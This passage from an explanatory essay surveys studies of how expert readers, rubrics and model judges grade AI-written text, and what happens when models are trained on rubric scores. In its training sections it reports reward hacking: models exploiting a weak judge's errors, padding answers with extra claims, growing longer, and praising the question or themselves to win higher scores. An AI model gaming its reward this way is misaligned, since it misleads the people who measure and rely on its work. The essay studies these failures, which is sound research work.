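The models in this experiment date from 2024, and newer ones write better. Surge AI's ranking has changed quickly. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 held the top three places when Surge AI described its method, after more than 5,000 blind comparisons. By August 2026 they had fallen to ninth, eighth and seventeenth, and Claude Fable 5 was first with 1,118 points, ahead of Gemini 3.6 Flash with 1,075. The ranking compares models only with each other, so it cannot show whether trained readers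 would still prefer a trained writer to the best model.

### Modelling what each reader likes

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to explain why earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions about AI fiction. They combined five collections of stories and synopses, with 1,471 texts and 101 readers in all. For four of the collections they report how often readers preferred the AI's texts:

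| Texts | Readers | Preferred the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Film synopses by ordinary people and a small model | 68 business students | 57.6% |
| Stories by people and 12 models, all from one prompt | 10 literature students | 23.0% |
| Film synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron and GPT-4 | 6 critics | 13.1% |
| Stories from *The New Yorker* and three models | 7 critics and writers | 2.2% |

The researchers measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and how much the emotional tone changed. For each reader, they trained a small statistical model to predict which of two texts that reader would prefer, and recorded which features the predictions relied on most. They then sorted the readers into two groups by these features, without using information about their backgrounds.

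Most lay readers fell into one group and most experts into the other, while the literature students were divided between them. Predictions for the mainly lay group relied more on sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading, and those for the mainly expert group relied more on range of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and changes of emotion. The texts experts preferred also tended to be less cheerful.

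This fits the idea that the two groups want different things, but each group read different texts, a weakness that Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided. The business students compared a small model's writing with that of ordinary people, while the critics compared AI stories with fiction from *The New Yorker*. The drop from 57.6% to 2.2% could be due as much to the human writers' skill as to the readers' training. The sorting into groups has the same problem, because a feature can help predict a reader's choices only if it varies among the texts that reader saw.

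Marco and colleagues also tried predicting preferences from a weighted sum of the features, which is how most rubrics work. A method that could account for combinations of features predicted them more accurately. The researchers suggest that the value of one feature depends on others, as in the example of the poems that worked with both rhyme and metre or with neither.

### When a rubric ranks models above students

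Expert readers who grade with a rubric may also favour a model's writing. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analysed the grades that three undergraduates in Korean language and literature gave to 30 argumentative essays, using a rubric with 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. School students wrote six of the essays, and GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 wrote six each.

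The students averaged 53.44 points and the models 71.79. Every model averaged higher than the students, and each of the three readers scored the models higher. Spelling and similar conventions accounted for 4.72 points of the 18.35-point gap, and a suitably formal style for 3.47, together 44.7% of it. All three readers gave every AI essay full marks for spelling.

The students did best on natural Korean phrasing and on creative content, and tied with the best model on creative expression. These results are only weak evidence that the rubric rewarded tidiness and missed talent. Without the points for spelling and formal style, the models would still have led by about 10 points, partly because they developed their paragraphs more fully and gave more evidence.

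Creativity would have had to count almost six times as much for the students to draw level with the models. The students led by 3.81 points on the two creativity criteria, which were already worth 20 points, and trailed by 22.16 on everything else. Even the students earned only 5.83 of the 20 points for creativity. The readers also barely agreed about creativity and natural phrasing. The reliability of a single reader's scores on these criteria was between 0.09 and 0.19, compared with 0.61 for the total.

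As school essays, the models' essays were probably better. Whether the rubric is at fault depends on what the score is for. A teacher who wants to know whether a ten-year-old can spell should give points for spelling. But a developer can't compare these models using a criterion on which they all get full marks, and scoring spelling and formality won't identify the one essay in a thousand that people would read for pleasure.

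The comparison is also a poor test of excellence because some of the students were in elementary school. The models led by 24.75 points at the elementary level and by 8.63 at the high-school level, though each level had only two student essays. The readers had also helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier set came from models. They guessed the source of each new essay while grading it, which could have raised or lowered the scores they gave.

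### How model judges grade stories

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had people and a model judge rate 200 short stories. Users of a Reddit writing forum wrote half of the stories, and five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the rest. A group of 115 people, ranging from professors to people outside universities, supplied 441 sets of ratings on 11 dimensions. The judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, rated every story on the same dimensions, one at a time. Neither the people nor the judge was told who wrote each story.

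People found the two sets of stories nearly equal, with clear differences only on authenticity and elaboration, where the AI stories did better. The judge rated the AI stories higher on all 11 dimensions. Four of them show how its ratings differed from people's:

| Average rating, 1 to 5 | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
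| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

The judge rated the AI stories about a tenth of a point higher on creativity, a preference no larger than people's. This difference is statistically significant only because the judge gave nearly every story the same top mark. The judge's bias is much clearer on novelty, where it rated the AI stories 0.70 points higher, while people rated them 0.15 points higher.

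The wording of the scale may explain some of the high marks. The researchers describe their scale as going from "poor" to "excellent", but the judge's prompt defined a 5 as "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of the quality. Any competent story contains clear evidence of creativity, so a judge that followed the prompt literally could give almost all competent stories a 5. The story about Maria's clock would probably get a 5 for elaboration too if the writer added enough detail about the clock's parts.

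The judge also ranked the human-written stories very differently from people, with a rank correlation of 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Even a good judge might have had a low correlation here, because each story had only about two human ratings, and an average of two ratings is noisy. Also, 105 of the 115 people were native Italian speakers and could read the stories in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories and may have removed some of what made them distinctive.

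Tutone and colleagues call the judge's bias self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories. It seems to have favoured AI prose in general. Choosing a judge from a different model family helps against self-preference, but it would not protect human writers if other judges also favour AI prose. The study tested only this one judge, which is much weaker than the models whose stories it rated.

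Surge AI reports a similar problem with EQ-Bench, a public ranking in which a judge based on Claude 3.7 scores creative writing. Its analysis found that the judge agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. However, Surge AI publishes a rival ranking, and 43% is presumably the lowest of several figures.

In an example from Surge AI, a user asked for a short story about leaving high school for college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. An older Kimi model wrote a story that compared the passage of time to "a hound circling a tree, nose to bark, tail to the past". An expert counted four metaphors in the first two paragraphs, found the story close to parody, and preferred a version by Gemini 3 Flash. But the EQ-Bench judge preferred Kimi's story on seven of nine criteria, including originality, coherence and the avoidance of clichés.

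On the other two criteria, "avoids verbosity" and "avoids poetic overload", the judge agreed with the expert. It had detected the fault that spoiled the story for an experienced reader, but seven other verdicts outweighed these two. Better weights would have helped, although no fixed weight would suit both this story and one that is meant to be richly written.

A judge can do better when the standard is popular taste. In *LitBench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched readers' preferences from Reddit 73% of the time. The gap between this and the 43% in EQ-Bench shows that a judge's rate of agreement with "humans" means little unless we know who those humans are. The gap doesn't measure the difference between the two kinds of reader, because the texts and prompts also differed.

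### Judging phrase by phrase

An overall preference doesn't show what an expert noticed, so Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked 26 professional writers to read passages of about 400 words closely and judge individual phrases. Half of the passages in the main study came from fiction in *The New Yorker* and half from two open models. The writers decided whether each phrase made sense by itself, fitted its context and was original. A phrase counted as creative if it met all three conditions. The study collected 8,618 of these judgements.

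Original wording was a poor guide to creativity. The researchers measured how rare each phrase's word sequences were in collections of trillions of words. Only about 9% of the judgements on the rarest quarter of phrases called the phrase creative. Some creative phrases used very ordinary words. One writer picked out "knowing that he wouldn't" because its bluntness revealed something about a character. A criterion that rewards unusual language would miss that phrase and might reward GPT-5's "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which did not fit its context.

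Saakyan and colleagues then asked five models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to find the phrases the writers had marked in the passages. The researchers scored the answers with F1, the measure PaperBench's developers used to evaluate their judges.

| Task | Random choice | GPT-5 with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finding original phrases | 9.6 | 41.3 |
| Finding phrases that don't fit | 2.3 | 13.5 |

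To score the maximum of 100, a judge would have to predict every choice of three different writers. GPT-5 did far better than chance on both tasks, and the other models did about as well, but GPT-5 was much better at finding original phrases than misplaced ones. A judge like this would tend to overrate ornate writing, because it would find the striking metaphors but miss many of the ones that don't work.

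In a separate set of comparisons between trained writers and models, the density of phrases that GPT-5 labeled original still helped predict which passage experts preferred, but the density of phrases it labeled misplaced did not.

*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) studies "slop", a popular word for the generic, low-quality text that people associate with AI. The researchers asked 19 people with experience in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy what made a text slop, and turned the answers into a list of faults, including irrelevance, repetition and an unsuitable tone. Three professional copy-editors then applied the list to news articles and short answers to search queries.

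The copy-editors hardly agreed on whether a text was slop overall, with pairwise kappas of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. But they often objected to the same passages. In the articles, between 64% and 80% of the passages that one editor highlighted overlapped with another's highlights. A rubric that lists particular faults may therefore give more consistent results than asking for an overall verdict, though someone still has to decide how many faults are too many.

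Three models received the same guide and were far more lenient than the editors. The editors called about a third of the texts slop, while GPT-5 did so for 8%, o3-mini for 7% and DeepSeek-V3 for 3%. No model agreed with the editors' overall verdicts more than chance would predict, but this is weak evidence against the models because the editors barely agreed with each other. When GPT-5 looked for one kind of fault at a time, it found at least one in 80% of the articles, close to the editors' 82%. However, it mostly highlighted different words, so a developer who compared only the two percentages would overestimate how well it worked.

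### Do experts see more, or want something else?

Experts notice some things that others miss. Surge AI describes stories in which a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair that was never there. Someone comparing two stories in a few seconds may overlook this mistake, but nobody would defend it after another reader had pointed it out. In such cases the experts' verdict is better informed.

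The trained readers' higher agreement in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues is weaker evidence, because they could have agreed either by seeing the same real faults or by having been taught the same preferences. The 28 readers came from similar American programmes. Readers with a different literary education might agree with one another just as closely but choose other passages.

In other cases, lay readers seem to want something different. Someone who enjoys a poem because its meaning is clear isn't mistaken. If a family wants a verse for a birthday card, the grade should depend on whether the family enjoys it, not on whether a critic finds it banal.

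Many disagreements probably involve both knowledge and preference. The line "My mind is a tangled mess" sounds stale to people who have met the same image in a hundred other poems, but someone who has read very few poems may find it an exact description of how they feel. The experienced reader knows how common the image is, but that knowledge matters only if they also care about freshness. Hume similarly observed that people who have seen nothing better will admire a crude painting.

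Experts may also dislike a passage because they recognise it as AI writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the passages through Pangram, a program that detects AI text. It flagged 97% of the ordinary models' passages and 3% of the fine-tuned model's. Among the ordinary models' passages, trained readers were much less likely to choose those that Pangram rated as more likely to be AI-written, and the effect was much weaker among lay readers. Clichés and other measured features of style explained about 16% of this effect in trained readers. The rest could come from faults that the researchers didn't measure, or from readers who guessed the source and rated the passage lower because of it. Porter and Machery's participants rated poems lower when they believed that an AI had written them, and trained readers are probably better at guessing the source.

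None of these studies had experts and lay readers explain their choices to each other and then choose again in private, which would help tell these explanations apart.

It is safest to decide whose judgement "excellent" refers to before choosing the graders. If it means that the intended readers will enjoy the text, a sample of those readers can decide, as long as it is large enough to allow for their disagreements. If it means that a demanding editor would publish the text, lay readers are a poor substitute for editors, and so is a model judge that has only matched lay readers' choices.

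## What happens when a model is trained on rubric scores

A developer who compares story-writing models with a weak rubric may rank them wrongly, but using the same rubric as the reward in training changes the models themselves, because they learn to write whatever scores well. A model trained on the ten-item story rubric could end up writing many versions of the story about Maria's clock.

### The training loop

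Most of the experiments below use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16. Its choice of words is partly random, so the answers differ.
2. A model judge applies the rubric to each answer, and a program turns the verdicts into a score, usually a weighted average.
3. The program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's "advantage".
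4. The program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become likelier and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

Many versions also add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose that a model drafts four replies about the cracked kettle:

| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C | Draft D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the amount of the refund | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
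| Gives the waiting time | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Settles whether to return the kettle | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains whom to contact if the money does not arrive | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **Advantage** | | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

All four drafts give the amount of the refund, so that item adds 0.4 to every score and to the average, and subtracting the average cancels it. No draft explains whom to contact, so that item adds nothing to any score. Without these two items the scores would be 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, but the advantages would be the same. The model has therefore learned nothing from items worth six of the ten points. Even if the shop made the contact item worth ten times as much, the model wouldn't learn to give a phone number until one of its drafts happened to include one.

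Rubrics often contain criteria that don't separate a model's answers to the same prompt. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, had two small models answer 1,300 prompts several times each. Depending on the model and the prompts, 17–26% of the criteria were met by every answer and another 20–33% by none. Together these criteria carried about half of the rubrics' weight. The weights people had assigned were almost unrelated to whether the criteria separated the answers.

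The same arithmetic explains why an all-or-nothing reward can fail. Tyagi and colleagues rewarded only perfect answers. Qwen3-4B scored 28.0% on a hard part of HealthBench before this training and 27.8% after it, compared with 29.6% after training on the ordinary weighted average. When hardly any answer is perfect, every answer in nearly every group scores zero, so the model has almost nothing to learn from.

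### A right-or-wrong check is a rubric with one item

Training on mathematics uses the same loop with a simpler reward. If the only criterion is "gives 391 as the answer to 17 × 23", with a weight of 1, a program can do the grading, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that training on right-or-wrong checks is therefore a special case of training on rubrics.

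A developer can also mix the two kinds of grading within one task. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for questions about images. Where a criterion had an exact answer, such as the time on a clock, a language model copied the value from the response and a program compared it with the correct one. The language model wasn't given the correct value, because it might have copied that instead. A model judge graded the response on the other criteria. Depending on the training questions, the average score across 15 tests was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than after training on right-or-wrong checks alone.

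### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested whether a rubric gives a better reward than a judge's overall rating. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions. OpenAI models wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer and labelled every item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. GPT-4o mini then judged 16 answers to each question.

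The researchers combined the rubric items in two ways. In explicit combination, the judge scored each item and a program calculated the weighted average, with weights of 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. In implicit combination, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10, so it determined how much each item counted.

For comparison, they trained other copies of the model on ratings from 1 to 10 that the judge gave without a rubric, either from the answer alone or by comparing it with the reference answer. They also tried a fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise".

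Implicit combination worked best overall. In the version published at the 2026 ICLR conference, Gunjal and colleagues report that it beat training on ratings of the answer alone by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions. These are relative gains, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20 to about 26. Implicit combination did only slightly better than training on ratings that used the reference answer, and generic criteria did worse than criteria written for each question.

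GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench answers after training, so some of the gain there may come from the model learning what GPT-4o mini accepts. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more convincing, because its multiple-choice questions have an answer key.

A further experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained the model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others:

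| Reward in training | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rating with a model-written rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The rubric alone added 8.1 points, the reference answer alone 7.8, and both together 12.0. A developer who already has good reference answers should therefore expect rubrics to add less than the headline figures. Training on the physicians' rubrics gave 34.8%, about the same as training on model-written rubrics based on reference answers.

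Removing the pitfalls from the rubrics made no difference to the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the models that wrote the rubrics were bad at predicting which mistakes the trained model would make.

### Good enough for testing, too weak for training

Suppose the kettle rubric has no criterion for length. A long email is more likely to contain all the required information, so longer drafts score slightly better on average. The shop would hardly notice this when testing ordinary drafts. But training on these scores makes the model write longer drafts each round, until a customer with a cracked kettle receives a full page.

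Yu and colleagues observe that grading errors only add noise to a test, but training on the scores gives the model an incentive to exploit any systematic error. The reward can keep rising while true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimization. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* treats over-optimization as a form of overfitting, in which the model fits one imperfect list of criteria too closely.

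In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied two causes of reward hacking: judges that misapply the rubric and rubrics that leave things out. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three much stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results.

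**Errors by the judge.** Before training, the judge, GPT-4o mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical rubric items, which might be acceptable for a rough test. Among the medical items that it newly marked as met during training, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% at first to 65% by the end. Newly accepted items are probably harder to judge than most, but that doesn't explain the increase. The judge was the same throughout, but training had changed the answers to exploit its mistakes.

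With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Similarly, HealthBench scores were still rising at the end of training with the stronger judge, but with the weak judge they peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450.

The errors fell into three groups of roughly equal size. The judge accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. Splitting criteria that contain an "and" could prevent some errors of the first kind.

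**Gaps in the rubric.** A better judge did not solve the problem. Using the rubric, the panel preferred the medical model trained with the strong judge over the untrained model on 85.8% of the prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the *untrained* model on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

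About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding faults or on independently checked correctness. The facts an answer should include are easier to list than the many ways it can be misleading or long-winded. The model could gain points by adding claims, and it lost little when some of them were false. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether more penalties would have prevented this.

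No person compared the two models' answers, and each condition had only one training run. Differences in preference alone are unlikely to explain the result. Some patients might prefer more complete answers than the panel did, but few would accept less correct answers to get them.

A developer can watch for judge errors by having two judges grade the same answers. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from a different family regrades the model's answers every 20 training steps, and a widening gap between the two judges' scores is the warning sign. This check can't reveal what the rubric leaves out, because both judges use the same criteria. Someone has to compare the answers without the rubric to find those omissions.

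Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrank as the model learned. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked, although the training reward was still rising.

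### Why errors among the best answers cost most

Chen and colleagues consider rubrics relatively weak at telling excellent outputs from good ones. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that training needs this ability most.

Their argument starts from a standard result about training with a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the ideal case, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

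p₀ × e^(r/β)

where p₀ is the answer's original probability, r is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rewards have an exponential effect. If β is 0.1, an answer with a reward of 0.9 has its probability multiplied by a factor 55 times as large as an answer with a reward of 0.5. The trained model therefore writes mostly answers that scored near the top, and mistakes in ranking the poor ones hardly matter, because it rarely writes them any more.

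Zhang and colleagues turn this into a formula for how often the trained model's answer would beat one from the original model:

win rate = ∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

Rewards and true quality both run evenly from 0 for the worst answer to 1 for the best, and q(u) is the true quality of an answer with reward u. With β at 0.1, the formula gives these results:

| How the reward ranks the original model's answers | Win rate |
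|---|---|
| All in the correct order | 90% |
| Worst half in reverse order, the rest correct | 90% |
| Best half in reverse order, the rest correct | 60% |

The formula assumes that two equally good answers always receive the same reward. Real rubrics break this assumption, for example when the longer of two equally good answers scores higher. The theory therefore explains the harm done by ranking good answers wrongly, but not every way training can go wrong.

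To make the rubric better at ranking the best answers, Zhang and colleagues collect strong answers from other models and score them with the current rubric. A language model then compares the two highest scorers and adds criteria that distinguish them. In one medical example, two answers tied until the model added a criterion requiring the answer to say that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did.

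The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's responses to those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

| Rubric used in training | General | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
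| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four pairs of excellent answers from various models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and served as the final judge, so the win rates mainly measure how well the rubrics captured its own preferences. The researchers chose this design to rule out a mismatch between the rubric's author and the judge. On HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, the health model's score rose from 0.300 with the first kind of rubric to 0.351 with the last.

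In longer training runs on health and finance, models trained with the simpler rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. The refined rubrics delayed the decline but didn't prevent it, and they were still poor at ranking strong answers. On pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B, rankings from the original rubrics matched GPT-4.1's 40.3% of the time, and those from the most refined rubrics matched 47.9% of the time, with ties counted as errors.

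*RubricArmor* (2026), a newer method, improved on these results. It trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 everyday requests and had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The smallest model's win rate on a general test was 6.6% higher, in relative terms, than when it was trained on the rubrics from *Chasing the Tail*.

### Changing the rubric during training

A rubric written before training can't anticipate every habit the model will develop. For example, the model may start praising its own answers with phrases like "the following advice is the most relevant", which can lead the judge to rate the advice as relevant. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, therefore add criteria during training. At each step, a language model compares answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version and writes criteria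 for important differences that the rubric doesn't cover. Eight comparisons per prompt produce about eight new criteria, such as "The response avoids over-specification and over-enumeration."

On AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a win rate of 30.0% before training, 46.4% after training with fixed rubrics written by people, and 55.0% when the method added new criteria. On the version of AlpacaEval that corrects for answer length, the same three models scored 28.2%, 28.0%, and 30.4%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore seems to have come from longer answers, though the new criteria also brought a small gain.

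Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 36.2% with fixed rubrics to 38.1% with new criteria introduced during training. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a research assistant that searches the web and cites its sources, and it also changes its rubrics during training.

Tyagi and colleagues keep the criteria but change their weights. After each pass through the training prompts, their method, POW3R, checks how many answers met each criterion. It gives more weight to criteria that some answers met and others didn't, and less to those that all or none met. The standard deviation of the verdicts is 0.5, the highest possible, when 8 of 16 answers meet a criterion, but only 0.24 when 15 of 16 do. Each criterion's weight stays between about two thirds and one and a half times its original value, and each category of criteria keeps its share of the total weight.

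POW3R had the best score in 24 of 30 comparisons. On HealthBench, it raised the scores of three small models by 3.7 to 4.7 points, compared with 1.1 to 2.1 for fixed weights. On a test with questions about images, one model reached the same scores in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps.

On the same image questions, criteria for writing style improved the least, because the untrained model already met most of them. Changing a criterion's weight can't help when every answer passes it, even if an editor would still find the prose dull. Reweighting only helps the model learn the existing criteria faster, so if the rubric has gaps, the model might over-optimize sooner.

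*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) adapts a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each item is and how sharply it separates strong answers from weak ones. Training with this reward produced scores 0.8 points higher than training with POW3R and 1.7 points higher than training with the ordinary rubric reward. Median answer length was also 11–48% lower than with the ordinary reward, which suggests that the gain didn't come from writing more.

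Researchers at Scale AI wrote *Rubrics as Rewards*, *Chasing the Tail*, POW3R, the paper on adding criteria and the paper on reward hacking, and two of those researchers co-wrote all five. More replications by other groups would strengthen this evidence.

### Training on creative work

None of the methods for renewing or reweighting criteria has separate results for creative writing. The tests covered general instructions, science, health and questions about images, and *Chasing the Tail* also covers finance. Some of the general instructions may have asked for stories or poems.

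In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tested their method on creative work. They built more than 10,000 rubrics and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 5,000 examples. In early experiments, training only on rubrics for creativity and empathy lowered the model's scores by about 6% on two tests of instruction following, and training only on instruction following lowered its score on a test of emotional intelligence by 2.2%. The researchers call this a "seesaw effect".

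They therefore trained the model in stages. It trained first on checkable constraints, often graded by a program, and then on creative and social tasks with reference answers and criteria written for each prompt. Between stages, the researchers removed prompts on which the model scored very high or very low, because it would learn little from them or they were likely to be poor.

Training soon produced answers that exploited the rubrics. Huang and colleagues examined answers with suspiciously high rewards and wrote a new rubric for the tricks they found. It gave a score of zero to any answer that opened with praise for the user's question or included praise of the answer itself. This let them train for longer before the rewards became meaningless.

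| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing v3 | 77.82 | 81.89 |
| WritingBench | 75.65 | 80.11 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.55 | 81.70 |

The writing scores improved, but the score on one test of following instructions fell slightly. The table compares the trained model only with its starting point, so it can't show how much the stages themselves helped.

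It is also unclear whether good readers would notice the improvement. Creative Writing v3 comes from the developer of EQ-Bench, whose model judge often disagreed with expert writers in Surge AI's analysis. Huang and colleagues say they also collected people's ratings, and that standard tests did not consistently reflect them.

One of the paper's own examples gives reason for doubt. Its rubric for a "plain narrative" style calls for short, simple sentences, restrained emotion and no clichés. When the trained model was asked when in its life it had felt most alive, its answer was an invented story about a solo trek through the Alps. The story includes the words "My body was a symphony of ache" and describes senses "sharpened to a razor's edge". An editor would probably fail it on several of the rubric's criteria. The rule against clichés only works if the grader can recognise them.

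## Ways to capture judgement that a rubric misses

An editor can recognise a cliché without being able to define one. They can also say which of two stories is better, correct a weak paragraph, or name a writer who would have written it well. Researchers have found ways to turn each of these responses into a score.

| Method | What people supply | How it becomes a score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative judgement | Choices between two works | A statistical model places all the works on one scale |
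| Criteria with scored examples | A few criteria and some works already scored on them | A model judge scores new works in the same way |
| Criteria fitted to expert work | Finished work by good practitioners | A model rewrites the rubric until that work beats a model's |
| Written critiques | Comments on a model's outputs | A second model learns to write such comments and give scores |
| Edits | Corrected versions of a model's text | A model learns to score the corrected version higher |
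| Votes | Readers' votes for what they like | A model learns to predict the winner |
| Results | A decision whose effects someone can observe | The effects show how good the decision was |

### Choosing the better of two

Comparative judgement, which needs no criteria or points, goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people can compare two things more reliably than they can assign a value to one. After many choices, a program usually fits the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each work a strength θ. The probability that a grader prefers work A to work B is then

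P = e^θ(A) / (e^θ(A) + e^θ(B))

Suppose editors prefer story A to story B eight times out of ten, and story B to story C seven times out of ten. The model multiplies the odds, 8 to 2 and 7 to 3, and predicts that A would beat C by 56 to 6, or about 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C. A magazine can therefore rank five hundred stories without comparing all 124,750 pairs. The calculation assumes that all the stories lie on a single scale of quality, which is wrong if the editors' tastes are split.

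*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested comparative judgement against rubrics on legal work. It used 30 of the tasks that the legal AI company Harvey had designed to resemble work at large American law firms, such as answering the arguments in a brief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers from prompts that asked for excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities, including precision, nuance and analytical depth. The requested level determined the correct ranking of the answers.

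The graders were 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. On each task, a lawyer either used a rubric written by legal experts to score three answers, one from each level, or compared the three answers in pairs.

| | Rubric scores | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgements that favoured the higher level | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
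| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The difference looks larger in the rank correlations than in the single judgements because the correlations combine about 17 judgements for each comparison in each task. If the choices are independent and each is right 67% of the time, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54% of the time, the majority will be right only about 64% of the time. With only three levels, swapping two adjacent levels also cuts the correlation from 1 to 0.5. A developer who can afford only one lawyer's opinion per answer should expect a difference closer to the one in the single judgements.

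The rubrics may have done badly because most of their criteria didn't separate the levels. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on one criterion at a time, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. They tested only one set of rubrics, so a set written to distinguish good answers from excellent ones might have done better.

Length is a more serious problem. In 99.3% of the comparisons, the answer from the higher level was also the longer one. To see how much this mattered, the researchers had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again, after replacing the weaker answer with a new one longer than the excellent answer. The share of judgements favouring the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

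If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, about 66% of the lawyers' original advantage over chance was associated with length, and at equal length they would have chosen the excellent answer about 57% of the time. This is close to the rubrics' 54%, although the two figures come from different pairs and length may have affected the rubric scores too. Some of the preference for longer answers may be justified, since a longer legal analysis can cover more risks. So the study is good evidence that comparing pairs is quick and recovers this particular order, but weaker evidence that it captures legal quality the rubrics miss.

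The result is also limited because the researchers' prompt for creating the levels raised or lowered all six qualities together. A real brief may be deep but imprecise, and lawyers might find it harder to compare with one that is precise but shallow.

Nagl accepts that pairwise choices recovered the order better, but argues that rubrics should remain the default for legal examinations. German law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for their grade and requires examiners to reconsider the grade if a candidate raises substantiated objections. A candidate graded with a rubric can argue that the answer meets a particular criterion, but one who knows only that other scripts won more comparisons has nothing specific to challenge.

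The accuracy figures don't settle this argument, because it is about accountability. A rubric may give clear reasons for a wrong grade, but the candidate can use those reasons to look for the error. A developer who only wants to know which of two models writes better doesn't need to explain each verdict and can compare outputs in pairs. Yang and colleagues also suggest combining the methods by letting graders consult a rubric while they compare.

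Comparisons also cannot show whether any of the works is good enough, because the best of five dull stories will still come first. To check this, a magazine can mix in a few stories it has already published and see whether the new ones beat them.

### Criteria with scored examples

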